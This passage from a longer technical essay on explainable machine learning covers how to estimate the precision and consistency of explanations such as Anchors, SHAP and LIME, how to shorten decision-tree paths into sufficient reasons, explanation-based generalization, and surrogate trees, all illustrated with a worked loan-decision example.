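Later tests of Anchors found the same trade-off. *ReasonX* (2026) compares it with a program, also named ReasonX, that takes its rules from a surrogate decision tree. Averaged over 100 test cases, raising the required confidence made the rules from Anchors longer and reduced their coverage. The rules from ReasonX had higher precision and coverage on average, and their coverage rose with the required confidence. However, ReasonX can return nothing when its surrogate isn't confident enough about a case, while Anchors always returns a rule. Some of the rise in coverage may therefore come from dropping cases for which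 only narrow rules exist, rather than from avoiding the trade-off.

### Estimating the measures from a sample

The lender's applicants are few enough to count. For a larger population, one has to draw a sample of *n* cases, collect the model's decision and the explanation for each, and use the cases to check one another. Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator works like this for precision:

1. Take one sampled case and find the other sampled cases that its explanation applies to.
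2. Work out what share of them got the same decision. If there are no others, the score is zero.
3. Repeat this for every case and average the scores.

In symbols, let *N*ᵢ be the number of sampled cases to which the explanation of case *i* applies, including case *i*, and let *K*ᵢ be the number of those with the same decision as case *i*. The estimate is

*M̂* = (1/*n*) Σ (*K*ᵢ − 1)/(*N*ᵢ − 1), with a zero for every case where *N*ᵢ = 1.

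Consistency is measured the same way, except that one counts the cases that received the same explanation instead of those it applies to. As with fidelity, only the model's own outputs matter.

Dasgupta and colleagues also prove how large the error can be. If *m* is the true value, the average squared error satisfies

E[(*M̂* − *m*)²] ≤ 4/*n* + ( Σ *p*(π) exp(−(*n* − 1) *q*(π)) )².

The sum runs over all possible explanations π, where *p*(π) is the share of cases that receive π and *q*(π) is the share that count as a match for it. For precision estimates, *q*(π) is the coverage of π. The term 4/*n* is sampling noise and shrinks as the sample grows. The other term arises because an explanation that matches only one case in the sample scores zero, however good it is.

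The lender's tree has five paths, and the rarest covers 8% of applicants. With a sample of 1,000, the second term is practically zero and the bound is 0.004, which means a typical error of at most about six percentage points. A different system might have 1,000 equally common explanations that never overlap. Even if all of them are perfect, the estimate from a sample of 1,000 cases will average only 0.63, because more than a third of the cases will have no partner. With 5,000 cases, the average rises to 0.99.

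The number of cases needed therefore grows with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues show that (12/ε) log(3/ε) cases per explanation are enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε. They tested the effect by using decision trees as their own explanations, so that the true precision and consistency were both 100%. They grew six trees on the Adult data, doubling the number of leaves each time from 64 to 2,048. A small sample gave an accurate estimate for the tree with 64 leaves, while the tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 records, about two per leaf, before the estimate reached even 0.9.

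A low estimate can thus mean that the explanations are bad or that the sample is too small, and a comparison of four explainers mixes the two. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model on 80% of a collection of 10,433 film reviews, to predict whether each review was favourable. They used the rest to test the explainers. One of them, Top Coefficient, looked inside the model and highlighted the word with the largest weight. Anchors had no access to the weights. First Word always highlighted the first word of the review, and All Words highlighted everything. These are the averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews:

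| Explainer | Consistency | Precision | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first three rank in the order one would hope for. Knowing the model helped, and searching for good rules beat choosing a word arbitrarily. The zeros for All Words are wrong, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out. Highlighting a whole review repeats the whole input, so its true precision and consistency are both 100%. The estimator scored it zero because no two reviews were the same.

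The uniqueness column seems to be the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews. Dasgupta and colleagues describe it as the share of reviews whose explanation was unique. By that definition, half of Top Coefficient's explanations would have been unique, so half its consistency scores would have been zero and the average could not have reached 0.69.

### Explanations that never repeat

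A better estimator would not have solved the problem with All Words. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation in a sample is different, no method can tell a perfect explainer from a useless one. Their proof uses an infinite set of inputs, which a model divides equally between two classes. One explainer gives every input a different explanation, so its consistency and precision are 100%. Another pairs each input with one from the opposite class and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency and precision are 50%, no better than chance. But the probability that a finite sample contains both members of any pair is zero, so the sample contains only explanations that occur once, whichever explainer produced them.

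This limits what one can conclude from a guarantee of consistency. SHAP, a popular method that scores each attribute's contribution to the model's output, has such a guarantee. The scores always add up to the output minus a constant that is the same for every case. Two cases with identical scores must have the same output, and so the same decision. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore class SHAP as perfectly consistent by construction.

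LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one case, doesn't guarantee that cases with the same explanation get the same decision. In one counterexample, the model has two attributes and answers "yes" when both have the same sign. It answers "yes" for (2.5, 0.5) and "no" for (−2.5, 0.5). LIME returned the same explanation for both, giving the second attribute an importance of 0.44 in favour of the decision and the first attribute none. A person who knew only that explanation couldn't tell which decision it belonged to. Explanations that give only the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each attribute, have the same problem, because two cases can have the same gradient and different outputs. Adding a constant to the explanation fixes this.

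SHAP's guarantee that cases with the same scores get the same output is weaker than it sounds. It is nearly circular, because the scores add up to the output. It also covers only cases with exactly the same scores, which are very rare. On six datasets, the estimated consistency of SHAP's raw scores was between 0.00 and 0.03.

To get a usable estimate, Dasgupta and colleagues rounded the scores so that they would repeat. With one decimal place, the estimate for SHAP rose to 0.95 on the Adult data and 0.93 on records of a bank's marketing calls, while the estimate for LIME reached 0.77 and 0.87. On Avila, a set of measurements of handwriting in a medieval Bible, the estimate for SHAP was only 0.05 with one decimal place, but 0.71 when only the sign of each score was kept. No way of rounding was best on every dataset. Rounding also removes the guarantee, because cases with slightly different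 scores, and possibly different decisions, now share an explanation.

These tests measured the consistency of SHAP and LIME but not their precision. Measuring precision requires knowing which other cases an explanation applies to, and a list of scores usually comes without that information. *DISCRET* (2024) adopts both measures for explanations of estimated treatment effects, and it too reports precision only for methods that produce rules. For someone trying to predict the next decision, a missing precision score is worse than a low one, because a rule with 60% precision can at least guide a guess.

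### The same explanation in another population

All of these figures depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town with steady jobs, and 230 more people apply who earn under 60, have a debt ratio of 0.4 or less and have spent at least two years in their job. The tree approves all of them. "Income under 60" now applies to 830 people, 370 of whom the tree refuses, so its precision has dropped from 61.7% to 44.6%. The tree hasn't changed, and the reason is still true of the first applicant. Only an explanation with no exceptions anywhere in the input space, such as her full path through the tree, keeps its precision in every population.

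Dasgupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Adult data. They divided the test records into two populations and used the same model for both. In the first, about 90% of people earned $50,000 or less, while the second was almost evenly split between that group and higher earners. They compared Anchors, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations (which describe a similar case with the opposite decision), after making all but the Anchors explanations coarse enough for the same explanation to apply to more than one record. Every method's consistency differed between the two populations. Anchors was the most consistent in the first, at 0.934, and SHAP in the second, at 0.885.

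The split was artificial, since real populations don't differ only in how many people have high incomes. The scores are also hard to compare across populations. Even without an explanation, two cases picked at random will agree 82% of the time if 90% of the predictions are the same, but only 50% of the time if the predictions are evenly balanced. Relative to these baselines, 0.885 in the balanced population is the more impressive result. Dasgupta and colleagues regard the exact values as secondary and recommend the measures for comparing explanation systems. They advise checking an explainer on the population that will use it, and again when the population changes.

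A precision figure that comes with an explanation may not describe the lender's actual applicants. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the Anchors program, formally defines precision in Anchors as an average over a distribution of inputs tied to the case being explained. If those inputs differ from the people who actually apply, a rule can have 95% precision on the inputs and much lower precision on the applicants.

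Calculating an explanation's precision requires knowing the population as well as the model. The lender's tree shows which kinds of people are exceptions to "income under 60", but calculating the rule's precision of 61.7% also requires knowing that there are 230 of them. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study a general version of this problem in *Learning Conditional Averages*. Each input has a neighbourhood, such as the region an explanation covers, and the task is to learn the average decision in each neighbourhood from a random sample. For a rule that explains refusals, precision is the fraction of applicants in its region who are refused.

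They prove that the task can be impossible even when the learner knows exactly how the model decides every case. The difficulty comes from neighbourhoods that contain both decisions, because their averages depend on how common each kind of case is. Suppose one can pick arbitrarily many inputs that have such mixed neighbourhoods and lie outside one another's neighbourhoods. Then no sample size is enough for every population. Neighbourhoods with a single decision cause no difficulty when the model is known, because their averages are 0 or 1 regardless of who applies.

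### Checking a company's explanations from outside

People who receive explanations may not trust the company that gives them, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether applicants or a regulator could check the explanations by pooling them with the decisions. In their framework, an explanation is a region around the case plus a simple classifier meant to match the model there. When the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region, as an Anchors rule does, its error rate is one minus its precision.

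Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe the earlier framework as restricted to comparing cases with identical explanations. That is true of consistency, but precision already compares all the cases an explanation applies to. Their stronger objection is to averaging. Suppose one company gives everyone a reason with 95% precision, while another gives nine people in ten a reason with 100% precision and the tenth a reason with 50% precision. Both average 95%, but the second company gives a tenth of its applicants reasons that may be no better than chance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose choosing a tolerable error rate in advance and reporting the share of people whose explanations have an error rate at or above that limit. With a limit of 10%, the first company would score 0% and the second 10%.

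Estimating this takes many cases when regions are small. Checking an explanation requires several cases inside its region, and if the region covers one person in 10,000, most samples will contain none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the coverage of the smallest region. They also construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres. There, any linear explanation of a point on the outermost sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of attributes. With 20 attributes, that is less than one person in a billion.

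This dataset is invented. They accept that rules from Anchors can be both useful and checkable on tables with few attributes. For data with many attributes, they conclude that applicants who pool their letters can never be sure of the explanations, and that an auditor needs access to the model. Bressan and colleagues say their own results support this conclusion, since many small separate regions make averages hard to learn.

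### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Measuring each rule separately misses conflicts between rules. The lender might explain some refusals by "income under 60", with a precision of 61.7%, and some approvals by "debt ratio of 0.4 or less", with a precision of 80%. Both rules apply to 350 of the applicants. Someone who has learned both would have two opposite predictions for each of these people, and following the more precise rule would give the wrong answer for 120 of them.

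*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looks for such conflicts in Anchors by repeating the original experiments on three datasets, covering income, reoffending and loans. It applies four kinds of model to each dataset and generates a rule for every validation case. Rules with opposite predictions overlapped in every combination of model and dataset. Overlap was least common for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and most common for logistic regression. Explanations collected from many cases may therefore contradict each other, even if each rule met its precision requirement.

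Günther and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about rules with exceptions. They start from what the listener already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. The decision rules out some trees, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it leaves a group of models that is less able to fit random labels on a sample of cases. By this standard, a rule from Anchors with precision below 100% is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such trees can isolate exceptions in arbitrarily small regions, so for any finite list of other cases and any combination of decisions on them, some tree gives those decisions and still fits the rule and its precision.

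The precision figure is still useful. If a rule is 98% precise and the next case comes at random from the same population, predicting the explained decision will be right 98% of the time. But the listener can't know where the other 2% are, and they might all be people of one kind. Günther and colleagues find that the answer changes if the listener knows that the tree is shallow, because exceptions can occur in only a few places in a tree with few tests. The lender's tree applies at most three tests to any case.

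## What one path through a decision tree says about other cases

The first applicant's full path through the lender's tree has a precision of 100% in every population. This follows from how a tree works, so establishing it doesn't require a sample. But the path often covers fewer people than it could.

### Why a path has no exceptions

The three tests on her path mark out a box in the input space. Suppose another applicant's figures also lie in that box.

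1. His debt ratio is 0.4 or less, so the root test sends him down the same branch as her.
2. He has under two years in his job, so the next test does too.
3. His income is under 60, so he reaches the same leaf.
4. A leaf holds only one decision, so the tree refuses him.

Izza and colleagues put this in symbols. If *c* is the decision at the end of a path, then for every input *x*,

(*x* passes every test on the path) → *f*(*x*) = *c*.

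They assume that each input follows exactly one path, so the boxes fill the input space without overlapping. They also assume that no path contradicts itself, although they point to published trees with paths whose tests can't all be true of the same input. A reason taken from such a path would be exact but wouldn't apply to anyone.

The proof doesn't depend on the training data. The learning algorithm may have created a leaf based on three past customers, but the tree will treat everyone in the box alike, including people with combinations of figures that no past customer had. The path therefore predicts the tree's decisions for them exactly, even if the tree is wrong about them. It predicts the lender's decisions exactly only if the tree itself makes them, rather than another model that the tree was fitted to imitate.

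### The nearest approvals

Someone who has the whole tree can also work out what would have changed a decision. For each approving leaf, they list the attributes on which the applicant fails the tests on the path to that leaf. As before, both applicants have an income of 45 and one year in the job, and their debt ratios are 0.3 and 0.5.

| Approving leaf | The first applicant would have to change | The second applicant would have to change |
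|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 0.4, income of 60 or more | debt and income | income |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 or less, two or more years in the job | years | debt and years |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 or less, under two years, income of 60 or more | income | debt and income |

Some of these changes include more than is necessary. Both applicants could get a loan by raising their income alone, so we can remove "debt and income" from each list. The first applicant can then reverse the decision with either a higher income or more time in the job. The second needs either a higher income or both lower debts and more time in the job. Izza and colleagues call these minimal sets of changes contrastive explanations. They are quick to find because each leaf with a different decision adds at most one to the list.

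The path alone is a poor guide to these changes. If the second applicant paid off enough debt to lower her debt ratio to 0.3, she would be in the first applicant's position, and the tree would still refuse her. She might expect paying off some debt to be enough, because her path tests only her debt ratio and her income. Izza and colleagues show that, in any tree, a change worked out only from the attributes on the path may be just part of the change the person needs.

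The lender's tree is small enough to explain by showing all five leaves, but trees grown from real data can be far too large for that. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) trained trees on the Adult census records without limiting their depth, and the trees averaged 12,934 nodes. Nobody could learn a tree that size by reading it, so it matters how many other decisions a reason for one decision can cover.

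### Tests that the path does not need

The first applicant's path oddly lists a low debt ratio among the conditions for her refusal, even though a low ratio never counts against anyone in this tree. She also can't use the path to predict the decision on the second applicant, whose debt ratio is too high to meet that condition.

Izza and colleagues give a procedure for finding out whether a path needs a test. For each attribute on the path:

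1. Remove the tests of that attribute from the reason.
2. Starting at the root, follow every branch that an input meeting the remaining conditions could take. If the tree tests an attribute that the reason no longer restricts, follow both branches.
3. If this leads to a leaf with a different decision, put the tests back. Otherwise leave them out.

For the first applicant, we can start by dropping the debt test, because the remaining conditions, under two years in the job and an income under 60, lead to refusal on both branches from the root. If the debt ratio is above 0.4, the next test is income, and an income under 60 leads to refusal. If the debt ratio is 0.4 or less, the short time in the job leads to the income test, which also ends in refusal.

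If we also remove the condition on years in the job, only an income under 60 remains. Someone with low debts and four years in the job would meet that condition and still get a loan, so the condition on years has to stay. The income condition has to stay too, because without it the reason would cover people with high incomes, whom the tree approves.

One pass through the attributes is enough, because if removing a condition from a reason leaves it with exceptions, removing more conditions can't eliminate them. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of attributes.

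The first applicant's reason is now "under two years in the job and an income under 60". It covers the 120 people on her path and another 100 with higher debts, and the tree refuses all 220. The second applicant is one of those 100, so the first applicant can now predict the second's refusal.

The same procedure shortens three of the tree's five paths:

| Path | Decision | People on the path | Reason after removing tests | People it covers |
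|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio above 0.4, income under 60 | refuse | 250 | unchanged | 250 |
| Debt ratio above 0.4, income of 60 or more | approve | 150 | income of 60 or more | 400 |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 or less, two or more years | approve | 400 | unchanged | 400 |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 or less, under two years, income of 60 or more | approve | 80 | income of 60 or more | 400 |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 or less, under two years, income under 60 | refuse | 120 | under two years, income under 60 | 220 |

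Two of the shortened reasons are the same, so there are four different rules, none with more than two conditions. Together they give the right decision for all 1,000 applicants. Some people fit more than one rule, but these rules can't conflict, as rules from Anchors can, because none of them has exceptions. If a rule for approval and a rule for refusal both applied to the same person, one of them would be wrong about that person.

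A shortened reason leaves out tests that the tree made, such as the test of the first applicant's debt ratio. An auditor who wants to know which attributes the tree tested therefore needs the full path. The shortened reason is more useful for predicting what the tree would do with other applications.

Another way to widen a reason is to replace exact values with ranges. If the first applicant learned only that an income of 45 and one year in the job were enough for refusal, she could apply this only to people with the same two figures. Izza and colleagues therefore state the conditions as the ranges tested on the path, such as "under 60". These ranges can still be too narrow. In their example from a published tree that predicts reoffending, the remaining conditions are two or three previous offences and an age of at most 25. The tree makes the same prediction for anyone of that age with two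 or more offences, but people with more than three are on another path. The procedure doesn't find this wider range because it can only keep an attribute's range as it is or drop the attribute. Izza and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### How common unneeded tests are

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI. Interpretable AI is a commercial tool designed to produce trees that people can understand, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees had at least one unneeded attribute, compared with 46.9% in ITI's. On one loan dataset, the figure for Interpretable AI was 73%.

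They also found that these paths cover, on average, 20.1% of the input space for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures are calculated by counting every possible combination of values equally, so they don't show how many real people would get an unnecessarily long reason. In the lender's tree, 350 of the 1,000 applicants would get one.

A path in a deep tree can be much longer than the reasons that remain after the removals. One path in a tree for thyroid records had 40 tests, while the remaining reasons had five or six attributes. ITI often tests the same attribute several times on one path, so part of the reduction probably comes from counting those tests as one attribute.

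Very small trees have the problem too. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) examines a textbook tree that uses two tests to tell crosses from circles, and one of its three paths has an unneeded test. Searching for the best possible small tree doesn't help either. Izza and colleagues took a tic-tac-toe tree from a program that does this. One of its paths tests five squares, but if the top right and bottom right squares both contain an X, the other three make no difference to the prediction.

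For some rules, no tree can avoid the problem. Suppose the lender approved anyone who met at least one of ten conditions. A tree has to test the conditions one after another. An applicant who meets only the last condition tested follows a path of ten tests and fails the first nine, even though the tenth condition alone is enough for approval. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree for such a rule has a path like this, whatever the order of the tests.

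They conclude that if an interpretable model is one with short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. In their example, unneeded conditions in an explanation distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. But the evidence seems to be mainly against giving people raw paths as explanations. An unneeded test makes a reason narrower but not wrong, and it is easy to remove. Training a tree with Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average, and removing the unneeded attributes from its paths took 0.06 seconds.

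### One decision with several sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be removed. The first applicant has only one: her short time in the job and her low income. The second applicant has two:

- Her debt ratio is above 0.4 and her income is under 60. This covers 250 people.
- She has under two years in the job and her income is under 60. This covers 220 people.

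The tree refuses everyone who fits either description, but she would learn a different rule from each. The first would let her predict the refusal of a neighbour who has a debt ratio of 0.6, an income of 50 and ten years in the job, and the second would let her predict the first applicant's refusal, but neither would let her predict both. The two rules overlap on 100 people, so together they cover 370, which is everyone the tree refuses. She wouldn't know they cover every refusal unless the lender told her that there were no other grounds.

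Which reason she gets can depend on the arbitrary order in which a program tries to remove attributes. If the program starts with all three and tries removing the debt ratio first, the debt ratio turns out to be unnecessary, and the program returns the reason about her job. If it tries removing her years in the job first, it returns the reason about her debts.

Researchers disagree about whether the reason about her job should count, because the tree never tested how long she had been in it. Izza and colleagues start from the attributes on the path and leave out reasons based on untested ones. They argue that such reasons give little insight into the other cases on the same path, and 150 of the 250 people on her path have indeed been in their jobs for two years or more. Audemard and colleagues count every sufficient reason, including those based on untested attributes. All of them can be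 used to predict decisions, since the rule about short jobs and low incomes is as exact as the one about debts. But that rule would be misleading as an account of how the tree handled her application.

Audemard and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small tree that recognises *Cattleya* orchids from four yes-or-no questions. One plant has fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, and its path tests all four features. Its classification has two sufficient reasons. The shorter is that the plant is fragrant and sympodial. The longer is that it is sympodial and has one or two leaves and large flowers. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, the path covers one, the longer reason covers two and the shorter reason covers four.

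A sufficient reason must include at least one attribute from every set of changes that would reverse the decision. Otherwise someone could make those changes and reverse the decision while the reason remained true. The second applicant could reverse her refusal by changing her income, or by changing both her debts and her years in the job. Every sufficient reason must therefore include her income and either her debts or her years in the job, which gives exactly the two reasons above.

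This connection also explains why the number of reasons can grow quickly. Suppose a lender makes ten checks and accepts either of two documents for each. Its tree checks for the first document and, if that is missing, for the second. If both are missing, the lender refuses the loan. An applicant who has all twenty documents can lose the loan in only ten minimal ways, each by losing both documents for one check. A sufficient reason for her approval consists of one document for each check, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such reasons. They all contain ten facts, so choosing the shortest doesn't narrow them down, and her path through the tree gives only one of them.

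Audemard and colleagues proved that even the number of shortest sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. They also counted sufficient reasons in trees trained on real data. In trees for the COMPAS records, the median decision had 16 sufficient reasons, with two typically tied for shortest. In trees that distinguish handwritten fours from nines, the median was 7,392,384, although there were typically only 61 minimal ways to change the decision. One image of a digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, and the two shown in the paper differ on many pixels.

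No one could read all of these sufficient reasons, and a single one may be unrepresentative. Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the necessary facts, which appear in every sufficient reason, and the relevant facts, which appear in at least one. Both are quick to compute. A second image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, but only 94 facts about its pixels appeared in any of them, and six appeared in all. For the orchid, the necessary fact is that it is sympodial.

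The necessary facts about a case are the ones common to all its sufficient reasons. They are a good summary of what mattered, but they aren't a rule for predicting other cases because they may not be enough on their own to settle the decision. The only necessary fact about the second applicant is her income of under 60, and a low income alone is a reason with many exceptions.

One could instead give people the shortest reason. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree, but Audemard and colleagues found it for most of the trees they tried. The fast procedure, which removes one attribute at a time, also often produced a reason just as short. But the shortest reason may not cover the most people. The second applicant's two reasons are equally long, and the one about debts covers more people only because of who applies. In a town where most applicants had just changed jobs,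 the other could cover more.

### Learning a general rule from one proof

In the 1980s, researchers used the same idea to make programs learn. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe a method that learns from a single example. It proves that the example belongs to a category, then works out what else the proof would apply to. Most learning programs instead look for what many examples have in common, which doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for the next case.

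The method needs four inputs. In one of their examples, the task is to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another:

- The goal concept is the category to learn about. Stacking is safe if the lower object isn't fragile or if the upper object is lighter than the lower one.
- The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- The domain theory is a set of general rules and facts. Weight is volume times density, one object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
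- The "operationality criterion" limits the terms that the learned rule may use. Here they must be properties that are easy to check, such as volume and density.

Without the last input there would be nothing to learn, because the definition of the goal concept would already be a correct answer.

The method then has two steps. The first is to explain the example by proving that it fits the goal concept. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stacking is safe. This proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the other object is an end table, but not the objects' colours or owners.

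The program then generalises by working backwards through the proof to find the conditions under which every step would still hold. Stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter than the lower one. An object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table's weight is 5, so the program learns that an object can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

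The two steps match the two parts of a good reason from a tree. The proof identifies the relevant attributes, just as the procedure for removing tests selects the first applicant's income and time in her job. The generalisation replaces her income of 45 with "under 60".

Like a path, the learned rule covers only cases to which the same proof applies. Putting a box on a sturdy shelf may be safe because the shelf isn't fragile, but the rule omits that part of the definition because the proof didn't use it.

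The rule follows from the domain theory, so in one sense the program has learned nothing new. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but call it somewhat misleading, since someone who knows the rules of chess still has a great deal to learn, even though the best strategy follows from those rules. The example matters because it determines which of the theory's many consequences are worth working out. They discuss a program that learns to recognise cups from a definition of what cups are for. Without an example, it might waste effort describing designs that nobody has ever made. Similarly, a refused applicant's case picks out a part of a large tree that is relevant to her.

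### When the rule is too narrow or the theory is wrong

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, object that the method often doesn't generalise far enough. It keeps the structure of the original proof, so the rule can retain unimportant details of the example. The problem is worse when a program builds its explanation from an expert's actions, because the expert may be inefficient. They imagine an expert who makes the glass for a light bulb wastefully, and argue that if the program has a better method available, it should put that in the general rule instead of the one it observed. The debt test in the first applicant's reason is a similar detail, included only because this tree happens to start with debts.

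DeJong and Mooney also criticise the operationality criterion, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as a fixed input. They think a program should work out which terms are usable as it goes, because that depends on what the program can do. By the same standard, the census weight in the Anchors rule is not a usable term for most people.

A rule can also be too broad even when the proof has no mistakes. In the cup example, the domain theory implies that an object is a cup if it is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that opens upwards. DeJong and Mooney draw a cup that looks like a small pail, with a handle like a suitcase's. It meets every condition, but it would be hard to drink from while holding the handle, because the hand would be in the way. They argue that adding "one can drink from it" to the definition would not be enough, because the program would also need the information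 that the same handle can make an object easy to lift but hard to drink from.

The rule for stacking has a similar weakness because it assumes that an end table weighs 5. If a table weighs only 2, the rule still classifies an object that weighs 4 as safe to stack on it, even though the object is heavier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that most real domain theories are imperfect. Some are incomplete, like theories of the stock market. Others, like the rules of chess, are complete but would take far too long to apply. A theory can also be inconsistent, as this one is if it gives the table's default weight as 5 while its volume and density imply another weight.

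The lender's tree quickly gives exactly one answer for every possible application, so it has none of these problems as a theory of its own decisions. A reason proved from the tree can therefore be wrong about the lender only if something else affects the outcome, such as an employee who sometimes overrules the tree.

DeJong and Mooney suggest using failures to repair a rule. When an object that should be a cup does not work as one, the program can go back through its proof and find the step responsible. Failures are easy to recognise when the rule is exact, whereas a single exception to a rule with 98% precision is no surprise. If the lender approves even one person with under two years in the job and an income under 60, the first applicant can be sure that the tree she learned about did not make that decision.

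## Where a decision tree stops teaching

One sentence is enough to teach someone the lender's tree, because its policy depends on a few thresholds, each on a single attribute. Many sensible policies compare attributes with each other, and a tree can only approximate those by adding leaves. The reason at each leaf remains exact, but it applies to fewer people as the tree grows. If the tree imitates another model, its reasons may also be wrong about that model.

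### A diagonal boundary

Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary along the line *y* = *x*. To put it in terms of loans, suppose another lender approves everyone whose annual income, *y*, is higher than their annual spending, *x*. Both amounts are in hundreds of thousands and range from 0 to 1, and the applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square.

An ordinary tree can't test whether *y* is greater than *x*, because each of its tests compares one attribute with one number. It can instead cut the square into *n* vertical strips of equal width and give each strip its own income threshold, set where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. Each strip then has two leaves, so the tree has 2*n* leaves.

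The tree is wrong in two small triangles per strip, between the flat threshold and the diagonal. Each triangle has a base and a height of 1/(2*n*), so its area is 1/(8*n*²). There are 2*n* triangles, which makes the total error 1/(4*n*).

| Leaves | Error | Average share of applicants per leaf | Most tests on any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 4 |
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 6 |
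| 500 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9 |

Halving the error takes twice as many leaves, each covering half as many people. The tree can find the right strip by repeated halving, so its paths grow slowly, and the justification for one applicant stays short even when the whole tree is unreadable. A single test of whether *x* − *y* is below zero would be exact and need only two leaves.

The first lender's debt ratio may be an attribute of this kind. If it is debt divided by income, the threshold of 0.4 is a sloping line on a graph of debt against income. A tree given only debt and income as separate attributes would have to approximate that line with small steps.

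The number of leaves grows faster when a comparison involves more attributes. If the lender compares income with the average of this year's and last year's spending, the strips become columns. The same layout then takes 578 leaves for an error of 1% and 55,778 for 0.1%.

### What the small rules still explain

Sheh and Monteath conclude that a tree like this supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations on these attributes. They consider its rules no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights.

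Sheh and Monteath's point about introspection seems wrong by their own definition. In the tree with 50 leaves, the strip for spending between 48,000 and 52,000 has an income threshold of 50,000, so the tree refuses someone who spends 50,000 and earns 30,000, along with everyone else in that strip who earns less than 50,000. This reason comes from the process that made the decision, and the amounts in it keep their ordinary meaning. "You spend more than you earn" would be a less accurate account of the tree, which also refuses someone who spends 49,000 and earns 49,500. Sheh and Monteath appear to judge the tree by how well it expresses the idea of earning more than one spends, but the tree doesn't use that idea, so an accurate explanation of it can't either.

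The comparison with weights is also overstated, because you can't predict any decision from a single weight, but a single leaf predicts the decisions for about 2% of applicants without error.

Their argument about teaching is stronger, because nobody will remember 50 rules, let alone 500. Wider rules help somewhat. The thresholds rise from strip to strip, so the tree refuses anyone who spends at least 48,000 and earns under 50,000, whichever strip they are in. That rule covers 26% of applicants, 13 times as many as the leaf it came from. Three rules like this for refusals and three for approvals settle 78% of applications. The rest are close to the diagonal, where each new rule covers fewer applications.

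People could also be taught that the tree approves anyone who earns more than they spend, which correctly predicts 99% of the 50-leaf tree's decisions. But this statement is a surrogate for the tree, not one of its rules. Sheh and Monteath's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that the tree's own rules don't teach the whole boundary in a way a person can remember. The claim also depends on their phrase "on these attributes", because the problem disappears if the tree can test the difference between income and spending.

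### Growing a tree to imitate another model

So far the tree has been the model that makes the decisions. Surrogate trees face the same trade-off between size and accuracy, and they also depend on how their builders question the original model. Trepan, the program by Craven and Shavlik, works like this:

1. Ask the network to label the training cases, and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could raise the tree's fidelity most.
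3. Generate extra cases that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 to work with, and ask the network to label them.
4. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the classes.
5. Repeat until each leaf almost certainly contains a single class, or until the tree reaches its size limit.

The extra cases solve a common problem in growing trees. Each split divides the training data, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the tests near the bottom from very few cases. Trepan avoids this because it can always get more cases before choosing a test.

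Trepan also allows tests such as "at least two of these three conditions", which an ordinary tree must spread over several branches. On a set of DNA sequences, Trepan's trees averaged ten tests, containing 36 conditions, and classified 91.4% of cases correctly. Trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the data, averaged 155 tests and classified 90.3% correctly. Richer tests can therefore prevent some of the shattering that Sheh and Monteath describe, although each test is harder to read.

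Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, refined how cases are generated. They estimate the distribution of the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, then draw new cases from the part of it inside the leaf they are about to split. In each of 12 comparisons, their trees were more faithful than those of CART, another standard algorithm.

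They also extracted a tree from a random forest that rated patients' risk of diabetes, and it revealed a pattern that a list of important attributes would have missed. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest gave a low rating to people with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these people had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on lowering their risk. Abdominal pain was associated with a very slightly higher rating across all patients, but with a lower one within this group. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, so readers of the tree learned how the forest rated patients but not much about the disease.

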